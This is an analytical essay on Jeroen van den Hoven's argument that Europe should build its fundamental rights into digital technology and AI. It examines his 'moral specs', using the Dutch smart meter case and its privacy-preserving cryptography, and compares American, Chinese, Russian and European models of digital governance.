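# Jeroen van den Hoven on a European approach to digital ethics and AI

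## Van den Hoven's argument and where he has made it

Jeroen van den Hoven is a Dutch philosopher who holds a chair in ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology and advises the European Commission on ethics. He argues that Europe should build its fundamental rights into digital technology, including artificial intelligence, to offer an alternative to both the platforms of American companies and the digital surveillance of the Chinese state. He also argues that Europe would gain economically from doing so. His academic work starts from value sensitive design, an approach that treats moral values as requirements in engineering design. The American researcher Batya Friedman and others first formulated this approach, and Van den Hoven's own version is often called design for values.

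### Posts and advisory work

He is scientific director of the Digital Ethics Centre at Delft, according to *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, a World Health Organization biographical page from 2024 or later. He also founded the Dutch Research Council's programme on responsible innovation and chaired it until 2016. He calls innovation responsible when the people involved can find out the consequences of their choices and the options open to them, judge both by moral values, and use those judgements as design requirements.

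He reaches the Commission through the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE). The Commission set up a forerunner for biotechnology in 1991 and replaced it in 1997 with a group whose remit covers all science and technology. Under *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), the Commission President appoints up to 15 members after an open call. They serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, and their role is only advisory. The group may propose its own subjects, but the responsible Commission department must agree to the work programme and also runs the secretariat, so the group has more independence in its conclusions than in its choice of subjects.

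Van den Hoven was a member of the EGE by March 2018, and his first term ended in the spring of 2021. The Commission reappointed him in early 2022, after a gap of most of a year. He told Delft's university magazine, Delta, that he had no idea why the gap arose (*The EU has let market thinking prevail for too long*). He is still a member in 2026. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *New EGE Opinion on Valuing Nature* lists him among the contributors to an opinion that the EGE adopted on 3 June 2026. The group had 11 members at the time, according to the European Commission's *Experts call for placing ecological sustainability at the core of EU policies* (2026). Several biographies call him a "permanent member", but the 2021 decision does not provide for that status. It limits each term to three years and membership to three terms.

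### The texts

He has published no treatise that takes the European argument from start to finish. The record consists of a book chapter, brief talks and interviews, committee statements for which he was rapporteur (the member responsible for the text), and academic work with co-authors. The main items include:

- 2012: a paper with co-authors on moral overload, the situation of someone with several values or duties who cannot meet them all in the present state of the world.
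- 2017: van den Hoven's *Ethics for the Digital Age*, a book chapter under his name alone on designing technology for moral values.
- March 2018: the EGE's statement on artificial intelligence, robotics and "autonomous" systems, with van den Hoven as sole rapporteur, as TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records.
- 2018: *Evil Online*, a book with the philosopher Dean Cocking.
- June 2021: the EGE's statement "Values for the Future", again with him as rapporteur.
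- February 2022: the Delta interview, on European values and the power of large technology companies.
- 2022: "Digital Modesty and the Future of Privacy", a talk at a Dutch data protection conference that appears in IAPP's *Jeroen van den Hoven*, a speaker page of the International Association of Privacy Professionals.
- 15 November 2023: van den Hoven's *AI and Ethics*, a speech in the library of the European Parliament.
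- 2024 to 2026: papers with co-authors on human control of AI, on trust in AI models for medicine and research, and on a just green transition, all on TU Delft's list of his publications.

The 2017 chapter came out before the EU's data protection law applied, and the 2023 speech came before the EU adopted its law on AI, so neither could draw on experience with the law in question.

### The argument in premises

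No text of his lists the premises one by one. Assembled from the chapter, the interview and the speech, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technology is never value-neutral. (See the section on moral specs.)
2. Today's dominant digital systems carry the values of American firms or of the Chinese state. (See the section on Europe's alternative to both.)
3. Europe has committed itself in law to other values. (See below.)
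4. Designers can build chosen values into technology. (See the section on moral specs.)
5. Doing so helps Europe prosper. (See the section on competitive advantage.)
6. Therefore Europe should build digital technology of its own, on its own values.

The first premise rests on van den Hoven's observation, made in 2017, that a digital system is a consolidated set of choices about interfaces, algorithms, default settings and much else. Those choices determine how far a message travels through a network or what a search engine recommends, and most users never notice them. Values can enter a system this way without anyone intending it. The fourth premise makes the stronger claim that engineers can build values in on purpose and show that they have done so. Van den Hoven calls the resulting design features "moral specs".

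The 2023 speech is the better source for the second premise. In it, van den Hoven said that large technology companies have shifted enormous costs onto society and kept the profits. He also spoke of powerful blocs that the EU regards as systemic rivals and that use AI to run society on different ideas of rights and democracy, though he did not name China. The fifth premise goes back to 2017, when he saw Europe gaining a commercial lead in technologies that protect privacy.

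The conclusion does not follow from the first four premises alone, since they would equally support a Europe that makes nothing and regulates what others sell to it. In 2023 Van den Hoven himself praised an instance of this, the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread beyond Europe because global firms adopt them to keep access to the EU market. If EU law can change American products, the case for building European ones weakens. His answer has to come from the 2017 chapter, where he wrote that law tends to arrive too late and too slowly and professional codes of conduct are too weak, so regulators often apply yesterday's rules to tomorrow's technology. This is a reason to work on values at the design stage, but it less obviously requires the designers to be European, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise.

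The fifth premise, which promises prosperity, serves a different purpose. Someone who thinks that Europe has a duty to its own values could accept the conclusion even at an economic loss. The fifth premise is for those who accept the duty but doubt that Europe can afford it.

### A "community of values"

Van den Hoven stated the third premise most directly in 2022. He told Delta that the EU is "an exceptional community of values" founded on two binding constitutional treaties, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. He said that for decades people had laughed at Europeans for talking about ethics and assumed that the real purpose of this talk was to protect the internal market.

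This is loose as a description of the law. The EU rests on the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the Union's values, including human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights. The Charter is a separate document, but Article 6 of the same treaty gives it the same legal value as the treaties, as the European Commission notes in the opening recital of its 2021 decision on the EGE.

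The Convention is a 1950 treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU that now has 46 member states. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it. All EU countries are parties to the Convention, but the EU was not when van den Hoven gave the interview, although Article 6 of the Treaty on European Union obliges it to join. The EU's Court of Justice had rejected a draft accession agreement in December 2014, and negotiators settled on a revised draft only in 2023. In the meantime, the Convention's rights bind the EU indirectly, since the same article makes them general principles of EU law.

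The slip barely weakens the premise, because Europe's legal commitment is real, though it takes a different route from the one he described. The word "exceptional" is harder to defend, because the Convention also binds 19 states outside the EU, including Turkey and the United Kingdom. The EU differs from those states in having the Charter, which contains a right to the protection of personal data as well as the more familiar right to private life.

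Van den Hoven's 2023 speech makes clearer what he thinks these values demand of technology. He set aside bias, opacity and poor data protection as real but familiar problems and turned to four that he thought deeper. The first concerns trust in knowledge. Generative AI imitates the descriptive use of language without aiming to represent the world, and he feared that journalism, science and politics might not regain public confidence. Democracy suffers too, as non-experts find it harder to tell true and relevant information from rubbish. He wanted more than defences against disinformation, and proposed experiments with AI-supported public deliberation.

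His third concern is moral responsibility. People are responsible for what they do only if they act freely, with knowledge and with control, and AI can take these conditions away. Someone who depends on a system for knowledge may be unable to overrule it without taking a moral risk they cannot justify at the time. He argued that such a person has become a component of the system. His last concern is immodesty. Those who hold enough data about people may claim to know them better than they know themselves, but he thinks respect for persons includes admitting that no amount of data captures a whole person.

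Little of this appears in the legal texts. The Charter opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. The main text of the Convention does not mention dignity, though the Strasbourg court treats it as part of the Convention's essence. Neither document forbids anyone to claim full knowledge of another person. Van den Hoven therefore uses "European values" for both a body of rights that courts enforce and a philosophical reading of those rights, and a European could accept every article of the Charter and still dispute that reading.

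In 2017 van den Hoven himself raised the objection that, according to empirical research, there seemed to be no coherent and stable set of European values, let alone a global one. He replied that every technology may favour some conception of the good life anyway, so designers who decline to discuss values leave the matter to commercial forces, routine and bad intentions. This is a good argument for being explicit about values, but it does not show which ones to choose. The 2022 appeal to the Charter can help with that choice, since a legal commitment holds whatever the surveys find, but it gives only general guidance. Courts can apply equality or the rule of law much more readily than tolerance or justice, and the Charter protects both privacy and security without ranking them when they conflict.

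### The EGE statement of 2021

In "Values for the Future", published on 9 June 2021, the EGE gives a more procedural answer: Europeans have to work out together what their values require. According to *Ethics advisors publish statement on values for the future*, a summary by LINO, Lithuania's research liaison office in Brussels, only a "profoundly inclusive deliberation on values" can secure a shared, egalitarian and sustainable future. The EGE also argues that values shape every human intervention in the world, whether or not people are aware of it, and calls for a more ambitious and proactive ethics with close links to participatory government.

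The introductory text in LINO's *Values for the Future* (2021) calls fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law, ethics and values the foundations of the European project, and says they give legitimacy to the solutions that Europe and the world develop. On this account, ethics is part of policymaking from the start, not only a check on finished proposals. The text warns that respect for these values is at risk inside Europe as well.

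The line about human interventions is a broader version of van den Hoven's first premise, and TU Delft's *New EGE statement on ethics and governance for responsible future making* confirms that he was the rapporteur. But the statement represents the group's position. The EGE adopts its texts by consensus where it can, and members who vote against one may attach a minority opinion, so no single sentence is evidence of his personal view.

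In *Ethics as a tool of value denial in the EU's governance*, the political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet (2021) argues that ethics expertise serves to impose consensus in EU policymaking. She says it makes contested proposals look technical and keeps bioethics deliberation among experts, at the expense of the wider public. Van den Hoven's description of the EGE gives her some support. He told Delta in 2022 that he had seen no major differences of opinion among the members, and added, "We are all professors of ethics. We will always find a way." The EGE's statement calls for the public deliberation that Littoz-Monnet finds missing, but an expert group can only recommend it.

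### The two laws

The Charter applies to the EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's page *Fundamental Rights and the Rule of Law*. It affects private companies mainly through legislation, and van den Hoven relies on two laws in particular.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, allows organisations to process personal data only on a legal ground such as consent or a contract, and gives people rights to see, correct and in some cases erase data held about them. It also covers companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU. One article requires data protection "by design and by default", which is close to van den Hoven's programme.

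The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as certain forms of manipulation and social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses in areas like hiring, credit and policing. Most other systems face light transparency duties or none, and separate rules cover general-purpose models.

In his 2023 speech to the Parliament, van den Hoven said the AI Act contained seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, accountability and "societal and environmental well-being". The list comes from ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group published in 2019. According to TU Delft, the EGE statement he had drafted in 2018 was the cornerstone for those guidelines. The final Act cites the seven in a recital as non-binding principles. Its binding rules for high-risk systems are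 narrower than the requirements he described. They cover matters like risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity, but not societal well-being, the broadest of the seven.

It is less certain than it was in 2023 that the EU will enforce even that much. Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese (2025), in *Europe wrote the AI rulebook. Can it deliver on its ambitions?*, warn that without strong institutions and firm enforcement, technology may push European values aside. Bieker and Nolan (2026), in *European AI FOMO*, go further and describe an "extraordinary shift" in the Commission's approach over the preceding 12 months, away from global rule-setting centred on fundamental rights. They attribute much of this shift to a fear of missing out on AI. The Charter has not changed, but on their account the Commission has become less willing to turn it into rules for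 companies. Van den Hoven's third premise is a claim about law, so it does not show that the Commission will do so.

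## Moral specs: turning values into design requirements

Van den Hoven's fourth premise, that designers can build chosen values into technology, requires a method for doing so. In his 2017 chapter, he borrows one from engineering called functional decomposition. When a client asks for a fast database, engineers break "fast" down until they reach something they can build and test, such as a reply within 200 milliseconds. Van den Hoven proposes to treat values such as privacy and justice in the same way. Moral specs are the concrete design features that result.

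Van den Hoven calls values "non-functional" requirements, as distinct from functional ones such as speed and storage capacity. Many engineers would class speed and storage as non-functional too, since they describe how well a system works rather than what it does. If anything, this helps his case, because engineers have long experience making vague qualities precise.

### From value to feature

The 2017 chapter only outlines the method. *Ethics of AI*, a handbook chapter that van den Hoven wrote with Buijsman and Klenk after the release of ChatGPT, gives more detail. The first step is to identify the values at stake. Designers ask everyone the system will affect, including people who never use it, what matters to them. These answers are not enough, because people may accept a technology that they ought not to accept. Designers therefore also need an ethical argument for including a value.

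Next they turn each value into norms, which state what respect for the value means in this setting. Under privacy, the three philosophers list reducing the risk of harm to individuals, preventing biased decisions and protecting people's freedom to choose. Norms then lead to requirements. For example, to reduce the risk of harm, engineers can make the data coarser, or add random noise to published results so that they reveal very little about any one person (differential privacy). Someone must be able to check afterwards that the requirement has been met. One measure is k-anonymity, which a dataset satisfies for k = 10 if every person in it shares their recorded attributes with at least nine others. Checking continues once the system is in use, because the designers may have missed a value or specified it badly.

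Unlike moral specs, an ethics code addresses the conduct of professionals, so an engineer can follow all of it and still not know how often an electricity meter should transmit. Van den Hoven criticises a form of legal compliance in which lawyers first examine a design when it is already expensive to change. Even the GDPR, which requires data protection by design, leaves engineers to work out the features.

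Training an AI model to behave well is also different from writing a moral spec. In training, developers adjust the model with examples and feedback until it tends to respond as they wish. A moral spec defines the result they need and a test for it, and training is one possible way to achieve that result.

Moral specs can also cover much more than software. In a 2022 TU Delft interview, *Developing and maintaining values in a digital society*, van den Hoven called the algorithm a very small part of a large system of people, rules and machines. He said that whether you pay the guards well matters just as much for security. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of Uber, whose prices rose automatically during a 2014 hostage crisis in Sydney. Uber eventually set up a control room where a person could switch off the algorithm in an emergency.

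### The Dutch smart meter

Van den Hoven's main example is the Dutch plan to put a smart electricity meter in every home, so that electricity companies could predict peaks in demand and the country could meet EU climate targets for 2020. He says the meter could record a household's use every 7 seconds and store the data with the electricity companies. With some effort, someone could work out which film the residents had watched. The upper house of parliament rejected the plan on data protection grounds. Van den Hoven writes that the problem would probably not have arisen if the engineers had built privacy into the system at every level from the start.

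Van den Hoven does not carry out the decomposition himself, but it can be roughly sketched using two papers he cites on cryptographic metering, one by Garcia and Jacobs and one by Jawurek and colleagues. The value is privacy in the home. A suitable norm is that nobody outside the household learns more about life inside it than a stated task requires. The requirements that follow from this norm depend on who wants the meter readings.

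To bill a household when prices vary by the hour, the supplier needs only a total it can trust, not every hourly reading. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2010) proposed a component on the line between meter and supplier that proves the bill correct without disclosing the consumption profile. It uses Pedersen commitments, which work like sealed envelopes whose contents can be added up without opening them. To commit to a reading x, a device picks a random number r and publishes C = g^x · h^r, where g and h are fixed public numbers. C does not reveal x, and the device cannot later claim a different reading. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their readings, and raising one to the power p multiplies its reading by p. The supplier can therefore use the hourly prices to combine the hourly commitments into a commitment to the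 total bill. The household then discloses only the total and the matching combination of random numbers, and the supplier checks them against that commitment. For 2 units at 10 cents and 3 units at 20 cents, the supplier learns that the bill is 80 cents but learns neither reading.

The grid operator needs to know the load on a street or a substation, which is a sum over many homes. Defend and Kursawe, in *Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid*, tested a way of computing it on 100 real meters with a Dutch utility. Each meter adds a secret key to its reading, and the keys in a group add up to zero. Suppose three homes use 2, 5 and 3 units and hold the keys 4, −6 and 2. They send 6, −1 and 5, which add up to 10, the true total. (Real keys are far larger, so the numbers sent don't reveal the readings.) Encrypting the readings took little computing power. In a group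 of 50, a meter took about 97 milliseconds to encrypt a reading, and the average load on its processor rose from 30.02 to 30.11 per cent. The obstacles were that the method had to fit existing communication standards, that one meter missing its turn made the whole group's sum unusable, and that the industry had to be persuaded. The two researchers spent more time on that than on running tests, and made their first breakthrough when they explained the protocol with Lego bricks.

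Residents can use the meter's most detailed readings to see what the kettle costs to run. For this use, the requirement is only that the readings stay in the house, and a local socket on the meter is enough to meet it.

### Would early design have saved it?

Van den Hoven's claim about the engineers is a counterfactual, and the parliamentary history supports only part of it. Cuijpers and Koops (2012), in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, describe two bills under which meters would have sent the grid operator electricity readings every 15 minutes, not every 7 seconds. In April 2009 the upper house refused to pass the bills unless the minister changed them. The senators objected to the detailed readings, but they were most alarmed that the meter was compulsory and that a household refusing it risked up to six months in prison, a penalty that no encryption scheme could remove. Cuijpers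 and Koops, who wrote the critical legal study that the senators discussed, agree with van den Hoven that privacy should have been a design requirement from the outset.

The dates are also a problem for him, because both cryptographic papers appeared after the vote and the engineers could not have used either solution. They could have considered simpler ones, such as displays inside the home and anonymous statistics. Cuijpers and Koops mention both and complain that the government had not studied them properly. A meter that kept detailed data inside the home would also have made compulsion easier to defend, because the case against compulsion rested partly on what the meter disclosed. Considering privacy early in the design would most likely have removed one of the two main objections and weakened the other.

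Amendments in 2010 gave households the right to refuse a smart meter or to have the operator stop reading it, and in 2014 the government decided on a national rollout. Van Aubel and Poll describe the resulting design in *Smart metering in the Netherlands*. The meter offers readings every 10 seconds, but only through a socket in the home. It stores quarter-hourly values for ten days, and suppliers may have them only if the customer consents. The operators keep no central store of readings, and they dropped a remote off-switch that attackers might have abused. In 2017 about 10 per cent of consumers refused a smart meter, and another 2 per cent had theirs administratively switched off.

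These are moral specs, though they aren't called that. However, the operator can still technically read an individual home's data, and rules rather than mathematics limit when it does.

Compulsion has since returned in a milder form. According to the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2025), every small connection must have a smart or a digital meter from 1 January 2026. NL Times' *Dutch households refusing smart meters face fines up to €1,650* (2026) calls the smart meter mandatory, but the regulator, in RDI's *Vervanging oude energiemeter* (2026), lets residents choose a digital meter instead. Further rules in the Staatscourant (2025) still provide for meters that cannot communicate or whose communication is switched off. Households that refuse face penalties of up to 300 euros, or 1,650 euros if they have solar panels. Hart van Nederland's *Weigeraars digitale energiemeter riskeren dwangsom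 van 1.650 euro* (2026) reports that about half a million households with panels are still refusing. According to NL Times, their motive is financial, because the old meters let them feed surplus power back at a profit. Privacy is no longer a major part of the dispute, which counts in favour of the redesign.

Van den Hoven's second case is the national electronic patient record. The upper house rejected it too, over privacy and security, after ten years of preparation and an estimated 300 million euros in spending. Van den Hoven draws the same lesson from it, but he names no feature that would have led the house to approve it. The case therefore shows that neglecting a value can get a project rejected, but not that a better design was available.

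### The duty to innovate

The meter created a conflict between saving energy and protecting privacy, an example of what van den Hoven calls moral overload. In 2017 he argued that if the state of the world prevents us from meeting two obligations together now, but we can change it by innovating so that we meet both later, then we now have a moral obligation to innovate. In his 2021 lecture slides, *Responsible Innovation*, he called this a "moral axiom".

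Philosophers usually hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Van den Hoven says the duty to innovate is an exception, since we may have it without any guarantee of success. This is hard to reconcile with his own wording, in which the duty arises only if we *can* bring the change about. The natural solution is to read it as a duty to try, which is not an exception because we can always try.

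A bigger problem is that the principle sets no limit on how much to spend on the attempt and gives no guidance on which obligation should give way between t1 and t2. Buijsman and colleagues are more modest, listing innovation as one of four ways to handle a conflict. The others are choosing the best available compromise, settling for an option that is good enough on every value, and rewriting the requirements so that they no longer clash. They also give an example of an innovation that may fall short. Testing an algorithm for fairness between men and women requires data on gender, which reduces privacy. Artificial datasets about invented people seemed to solve this, but critics found that such data may still expose real people.

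The Dutch meter illustrates the duty to innovate better than van den Hoven's own text does. If there is such a duty, it evidently includes getting inventions into people's homes. The government expected savings of 3.2 per cent on electricity and 3.7 per cent on gas, but actual savings were about 1 per cent. Van Aubel and Poll blame the lack of live feedback, since most households saw only a bill or a two-monthly summary. A home display connected to the meter's local socket can serve both saving and privacy, because the data need not leave the house. One supplier found savings of 6.1 per cent on gas and 3.2 per cent on electricity with its own display. Britain included displays in its rollout, while the Netherlands left them to the market.

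### Moral specs for AI

In 2019 van den Hoven extended the idea to AI in an interview for a Dutch online course. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Ethics on the AI Drawing Board* (2019), he said that a product should have specifications for its social aspect, moral considerations and who is responsible, just as it has technical specifications.

His 2023 speech to the European Parliament contains the most promising material for such specifications. Van den Hoven points out that a lazy chair is built to suit lazy people, rather than being lazy itself. Responsible AI should likewise suit people who are trying to act responsibly, which means protecting the conditions of responsibility: knowledge, control and freedom from coercion. Someone who lacks one of these has a valid excuse, unless the lack is their own doing, so a badly designed system can give everyone who works with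 it an excuse.

The hardest case is the user who may overrule a system but cannot justify doing so. For example, a hospital might use software that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software is usually right but gives no reasons. If a doctor ignores a warning and the patient dies, the doctor has only a hunch to justify the decision. Obeying is the only choice the doctor can defend, so an override button gives them no real authority to overrule the software.

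The following specs for this imaginary system are an illustration and do not come from van den Hoven. The numbers are arbitrary.

| Condition | Norm | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The doctor can judge when a warning deserves trust | The screen shows how often the system was right about similar patients | Doctors catch 80 per cent of planted errors in a trial |
| Control | Overruling is a real option at the bedside | A second doctor reviews a disputed warning within 15 minutes | The hospital logs every response time |
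| Freedom from coercion | Nobody suffers for reasoned disagreement | The hospital keeps overrulings out of staff appraisals | An outsider audits the appraisals each year |

The requirement in the second row addresses the moral risk, because the doctor no longer has to choose between obeying the software and taking the risk of overriding it alone. It is also the most expensive requirement, and a hospital that bought the software to save staff time may not want to pay for it. Two of the three requirements apply to the hospital rather than the software.

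Moral requirements can sometimes be met with little sacrifice. Buijsman and colleagues describe an insurer in New Zealand that automatically pays every claim its AI approves and sends every possible rejection to a person. Almost 95 per cent of claims go through nearly at once, and an identifiable employee is responsible for each refusal. This works because fraud is rare and a wrong payment costs little. Buijsman and colleagues warn that the same approach would not work for medical diagnosis.

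### Objections

Critics may call this moralism and ask why engineers should impose values on users at all. Van den Hoven replies, as he does to doubts about shared European values, that the alternative is values nobody has examined. His reply doesn't settle who decides which values to use. Buijsman and colleagues want to consult the people affected and then test what they say against ethical theory, which leaves the final decision to whoever applies the theory.

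The engineering association IEEE has tried to turn the task into a profession. Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of its IEEE 7000 standard for ethical system design from 2016 to 2021, wrote in Social Europe that "value leads" should draw a company's values from dialogue with stakeholders in a particular context and set a traceable path from those values to the product. She is sceptical of top-down lists of principles. Traceability helps because outsiders can see where a requirement came from and dispute it. But a value lead must also tell true human value from monetary gain, so the dispute over who has the authority to decide becomes a dispute over that person's judgement. For public infrastructure, a parliament has a better claim to decide, as the Dutch senators did.

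In 2017 van den Hoven also raised a problem of timing, the Collingridge dilemma, but did not answer it. Designers can change a technology easily while it is new, but they know little about its effects. By the time they know more, it has become hard to change. Brown (2014), in *Britain's smart meter programme*, found that early decisions harmed privacy and later rules only partly repaired the damage. *Ethics of AI* responds that designers should design for change and keep assessing the system in use. The Dutch meter shows that this can work. Its specification had required from early on that meters accept software updates, so operators could disable the remote off-switch in meters already installed. But this approach helps only with changes that the design allows for. Some meters could not take the update, and Van Aubel and Poll think that secure energy trading between neighbours would require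 a redesign.

Disagreement over how to decompose a value is more damaging, and the meter is again an example. In 2008 the Dutch data protection authority examined the amended bill under the national data protection act and found it acceptable. Cuijpers and Koops examined it under the European Convention's right to private life and home, and found a violation. Both started from the same value, but the authority broke it down into lawful handling of data, while Cuijpers and Koops broke it down into an undisturbed home. The meter could have met every requirement on the first list and still failed the second. Buijsman and colleagues recognise this danger in AI, where optimising for the wrong measure of fairness can do lasting harm to vulnerable groups. They propose more philosophical work on what each value means, which may well improve the candidate decompositions but will not always leave only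 one.

The method is hardest to apply to general-purpose AI models, because decomposition starts from a use, and a model that drafts emails, answers medical questions and writes code has no single use. The Delft philosophers themselves insist that a value requires different things in a bank and in a benefits office. The obvious solution is to write specs for each application and hold whoever deploys the model to them, as in the sepsis example. Some specs can still apply to the model itself. For instance, it should not reveal personal information from its training data, and developers can test for this by planting invented secrets in the data and trying to extract them. Manipulation, another risk that Buijsman and colleagues raise, is much harder to specify and test for in the model itself, because whether a message is manipulative depends on the person who receives it and the purpose behind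 it.

Even a good test of a learned model gives weaker assurance than was possible for the meter, where Jawurek and colleagues could prove mathematically that their protocol hides the readings. There is no such proof for a learned model, and because a small change in the input can greatly change the output, even a thousand good answers do not guarantee that the next will be good. In 2017 van den Hoven wanted digital systems to be "demonstrably in accordance with our shared moral values". In the 2022 interview he asked for something more attainable, which was that if things go wrong, the makers should be able to prove that they had weighed the relevant considerations from the start and could still make adjustments. For general-purpose models, evidence of that care, together with test results, may be the most that moral specs can provide.

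## Europe's alternative to American platforms and Chinese state surveillance

Engineers anywhere could write moral specifications. Van den Hoven's reason for wanting European ones is his second premise, that today's dominant digital systems carry the values of American firms or the Chinese state. He argued against the firms in his 2023 speech to the European Parliament and in the 2022 Delta interview. The comparison with China comes mostly from papers he wrote with colleagues.

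### The costs of social media

Van den Hoven opened the speech with a remark Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, made about generative AI in May 2023. She said that people who were honest about social media probably wished they had not done some of it, and that the stakes were now much higher. Van den Hoven agreed, saying that technology companies had spent two decades innovating in regulatory grey areas and that society now had to deal with the propaganda, lies and conspiracy theories on their platforms while shareholders kept the profits. He thought it naive to have expected anything else from companies driven by quarterly revenues, and doubted that one or two corporate ethics committees would repair the damage.

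This is a criticism of a business model often called surveillance capitalism, in which companies earn money by collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it. The model is not essentially American, since a European company that sold targeted advertising and reported earnings every quarter would have the same reason to pass its costs on to society. The usual remedies for such costs are taxes, liability and regulation, which can apply to a company wherever it has its headquarters. The speech therefore makes a better case for controlling the platforms than for replacing them with European ones.

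Van den Hoven expected AI to pour "rocket fuel" on the problem. He compared technologies that obscure the truth to fog machines, because they make it easy to ignore other people's needs and one's own responsibility. On this view, the loss of trust in journalism and science is a moral problem as well as a practical one. To describe the damage to democracy, he quoted Barack Obama's 2020 warning that the marketplace of ideas cannot work if people cannot tell true from false.

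His worry about systems that supposedly know people better than they know themselves applies to states as much as to firms. He said some people already think a few likes on social media let them know you better than a friend or partner does. If an AI system has enough authority, it may be almost impossible to dispute its account of who you are. He argued that we owe one another an attempt to know each other in the moral sense, which goes beyond identifying someone by their passport and includes trying to see their life from their own point of view. Neither an advertiser who sorts people by what they will buy nor a government that sorts them by how loyal they are makes that attempt.

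### Public platforms

In the interview with Delta, van den Hoven partly blamed the EU, which he said had long let market thinking prevail. People assumed that anything innovative was good, and too few asked whether it agreed with Europe's ethical principles. Large technology companies ended up with a monopoly over Europeans' data. As an alternative, he suggested platforms that people create together democratically, comparable to public schools and libraries. His examples were Wikipedia, which he called "open, scalable and reasonably reliable", and a system that Barcelona had designed for public participation in municipal discussions.

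The analogy explains why a society might pay for a platform that the market does not provide, but not how to get people to use it. Unlike a library, a social network is of little use until your friends have joined. Van den Hoven conceded in 2023 that network effects and lock-in made it "very late in the day". A public platform, like a public broadcaster, would also need protection from the government that funds it, which could otherwise use it to control debate. Wikipedia's success is an argument for non-profit ownership, but the foundation that runs it is American, which shows that an American organisation can run a huge platform without surveillance capitalism.

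### Four models of digital governance

Van den Hoven, Pozzi and colleagues make the fullest comparison with China in *The European Approach to Artificial Intelligence across Geo-political Models of Digital Governance*, published in 2024 but written around 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. They argue that the largest powers promote technology in ways that reflect their culture, politics and economy. The table describes their four models, with facts from the paper that complicate each one.

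| Power | Model | Values it is said to mirror | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Corporate control | Libertarianism, and a view of people as self-interested economic agents | Federal fines for companies that mislead consumers; Illinois and Colorado laws on AI in job interviews and insurance |
| China | State control | One-party socialism, with behaviourist and utilitarian ideas | Open tension between the government and Alibaba |
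| Russia | State control | Illiberalism, conservatism and "guided democracy" | Little interest in regulating the internet before the 2010s |
| European Union | Protection of individuals | Autonomy, freedom and dignity | France gives more weight to strategic planning than to direct regulation |

American privacy law covers particular sectors, such as health. In other sectors, lawmakers rely on customers to leave companies that misuse data, and on lawsuits once someone can prove harm. China gave its leading companies separate tasks in its AI plans (driverless cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent). It also uses facial recognition and a social credit system to govern conduct. Russia passed a law in 2019 requiring internet traffic to pass through exchange points approved by the regulator.

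Van den Hoven and his co-authors consider both American surveillance capitalism and Chinese state surveillance "antithetical" to a European idea of the good society. They also worry that China's growth suggests to governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America that a country can prosper from digital technology without liberal rights. They want the EU to offer those governments another example.

### Does governance mirror a society's values?

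The complications in the table are compatible with the mirror thesis, because every large society holds conflicting values. But they make the thesis hard to test, since almost any policy will reflect a value that somebody in the country holds. The comparison does include a prediction that can be checked. Van den Hoven and colleagues expected the United States to keep its free-market preference and avoid the European practice of setting conditions in advance, though they saw hints of a tougher line towards the most powerful companies.

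In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. An executive order of the same month disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. This is probably because governments of all kinds take control of a technology once they think national security depends on it, since American values are unlikely to have changed that much in four years. The 2024 paper also hints at this when it lists, among the advantages to the state, the legal capacity to use national companies as sources of intelligence, in identical words for the United States and China.

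The Covid contact-tracing apps are another awkward case. According to the paper, China and South Korea both got their populations to adopt the apps quickly, although South Korea is a democracy, while uptake was low in both Europe and the United States. Van den Hoven and his co-authors attribute the low American uptake to libertarian distrust of government and the low European uptake mainly to privacy criticism and a lack of incentives. These explanations may all be true, but Europe and the United States had similar uptake despite their different values, as did China and South Korea despite their very different political systems.

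The paper also contains a rival explanation for Europe's strict rules. Few large internet companies are based in the EU, so its regulators could impose constraints without much pressure from a domestic industry. If this is right, the GDPR resulted from Europe's weakness in technology as well as its respect for dignity. This explanation also raises a problem for van den Hoven's programme, because successful European platforms would have strong reason to lobby against the rules meant to shape them.

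The thesis holds in a weaker form, because a government's values affect what limits it accepts, though they may not predict how much control it takes. An American company can challenge an order in independent courts and criticise it in public. When Beijing opened its investigation of Alibaba in 2020, the media linked it to founder Jack Ma's public criticism of government policy. This difference matters to anyone choosing a supplier, and it makes van den Hoven's habit of contrasting Europe with both powers at once somewhat misleading.

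### Levels of digital sovereignty

The other half of the European alternative is digital sovereignty, the ability of a state, a group of states or a person to control the digital technology and data they depend on. Van den Hoven, Comandé and colleagues discuss it at several levels in *Towards a Digital Ecosystem of Trust* (2021).

For individuals, the European alternative means control over their own data and identity. With a self-sovereign identity, people hold their own credentials and decide what to show to whom, instead of logging in everywhere through an account that a large company controls. The paper describes experiments that give patients control of their medical data. It also names two decentralised projects as European in origin: PeerTube, a video platform, and Solid, which lets people keep their data in their own data stores. But Solid began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,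 under Tim Berners-Lee, the British inventor of the web.

For communities, the aim is to replace data monopolies with data commons. People who use a city's digital services produce data about transport, energy or pollution. A company can claim exclusive rights in that data, or citizens can govern it together and open it to researchers and planners. Van den Hoven and his co-authors admit that sharing the data is in tension with privacy, because it may reveal where someone lives or how ill they are.

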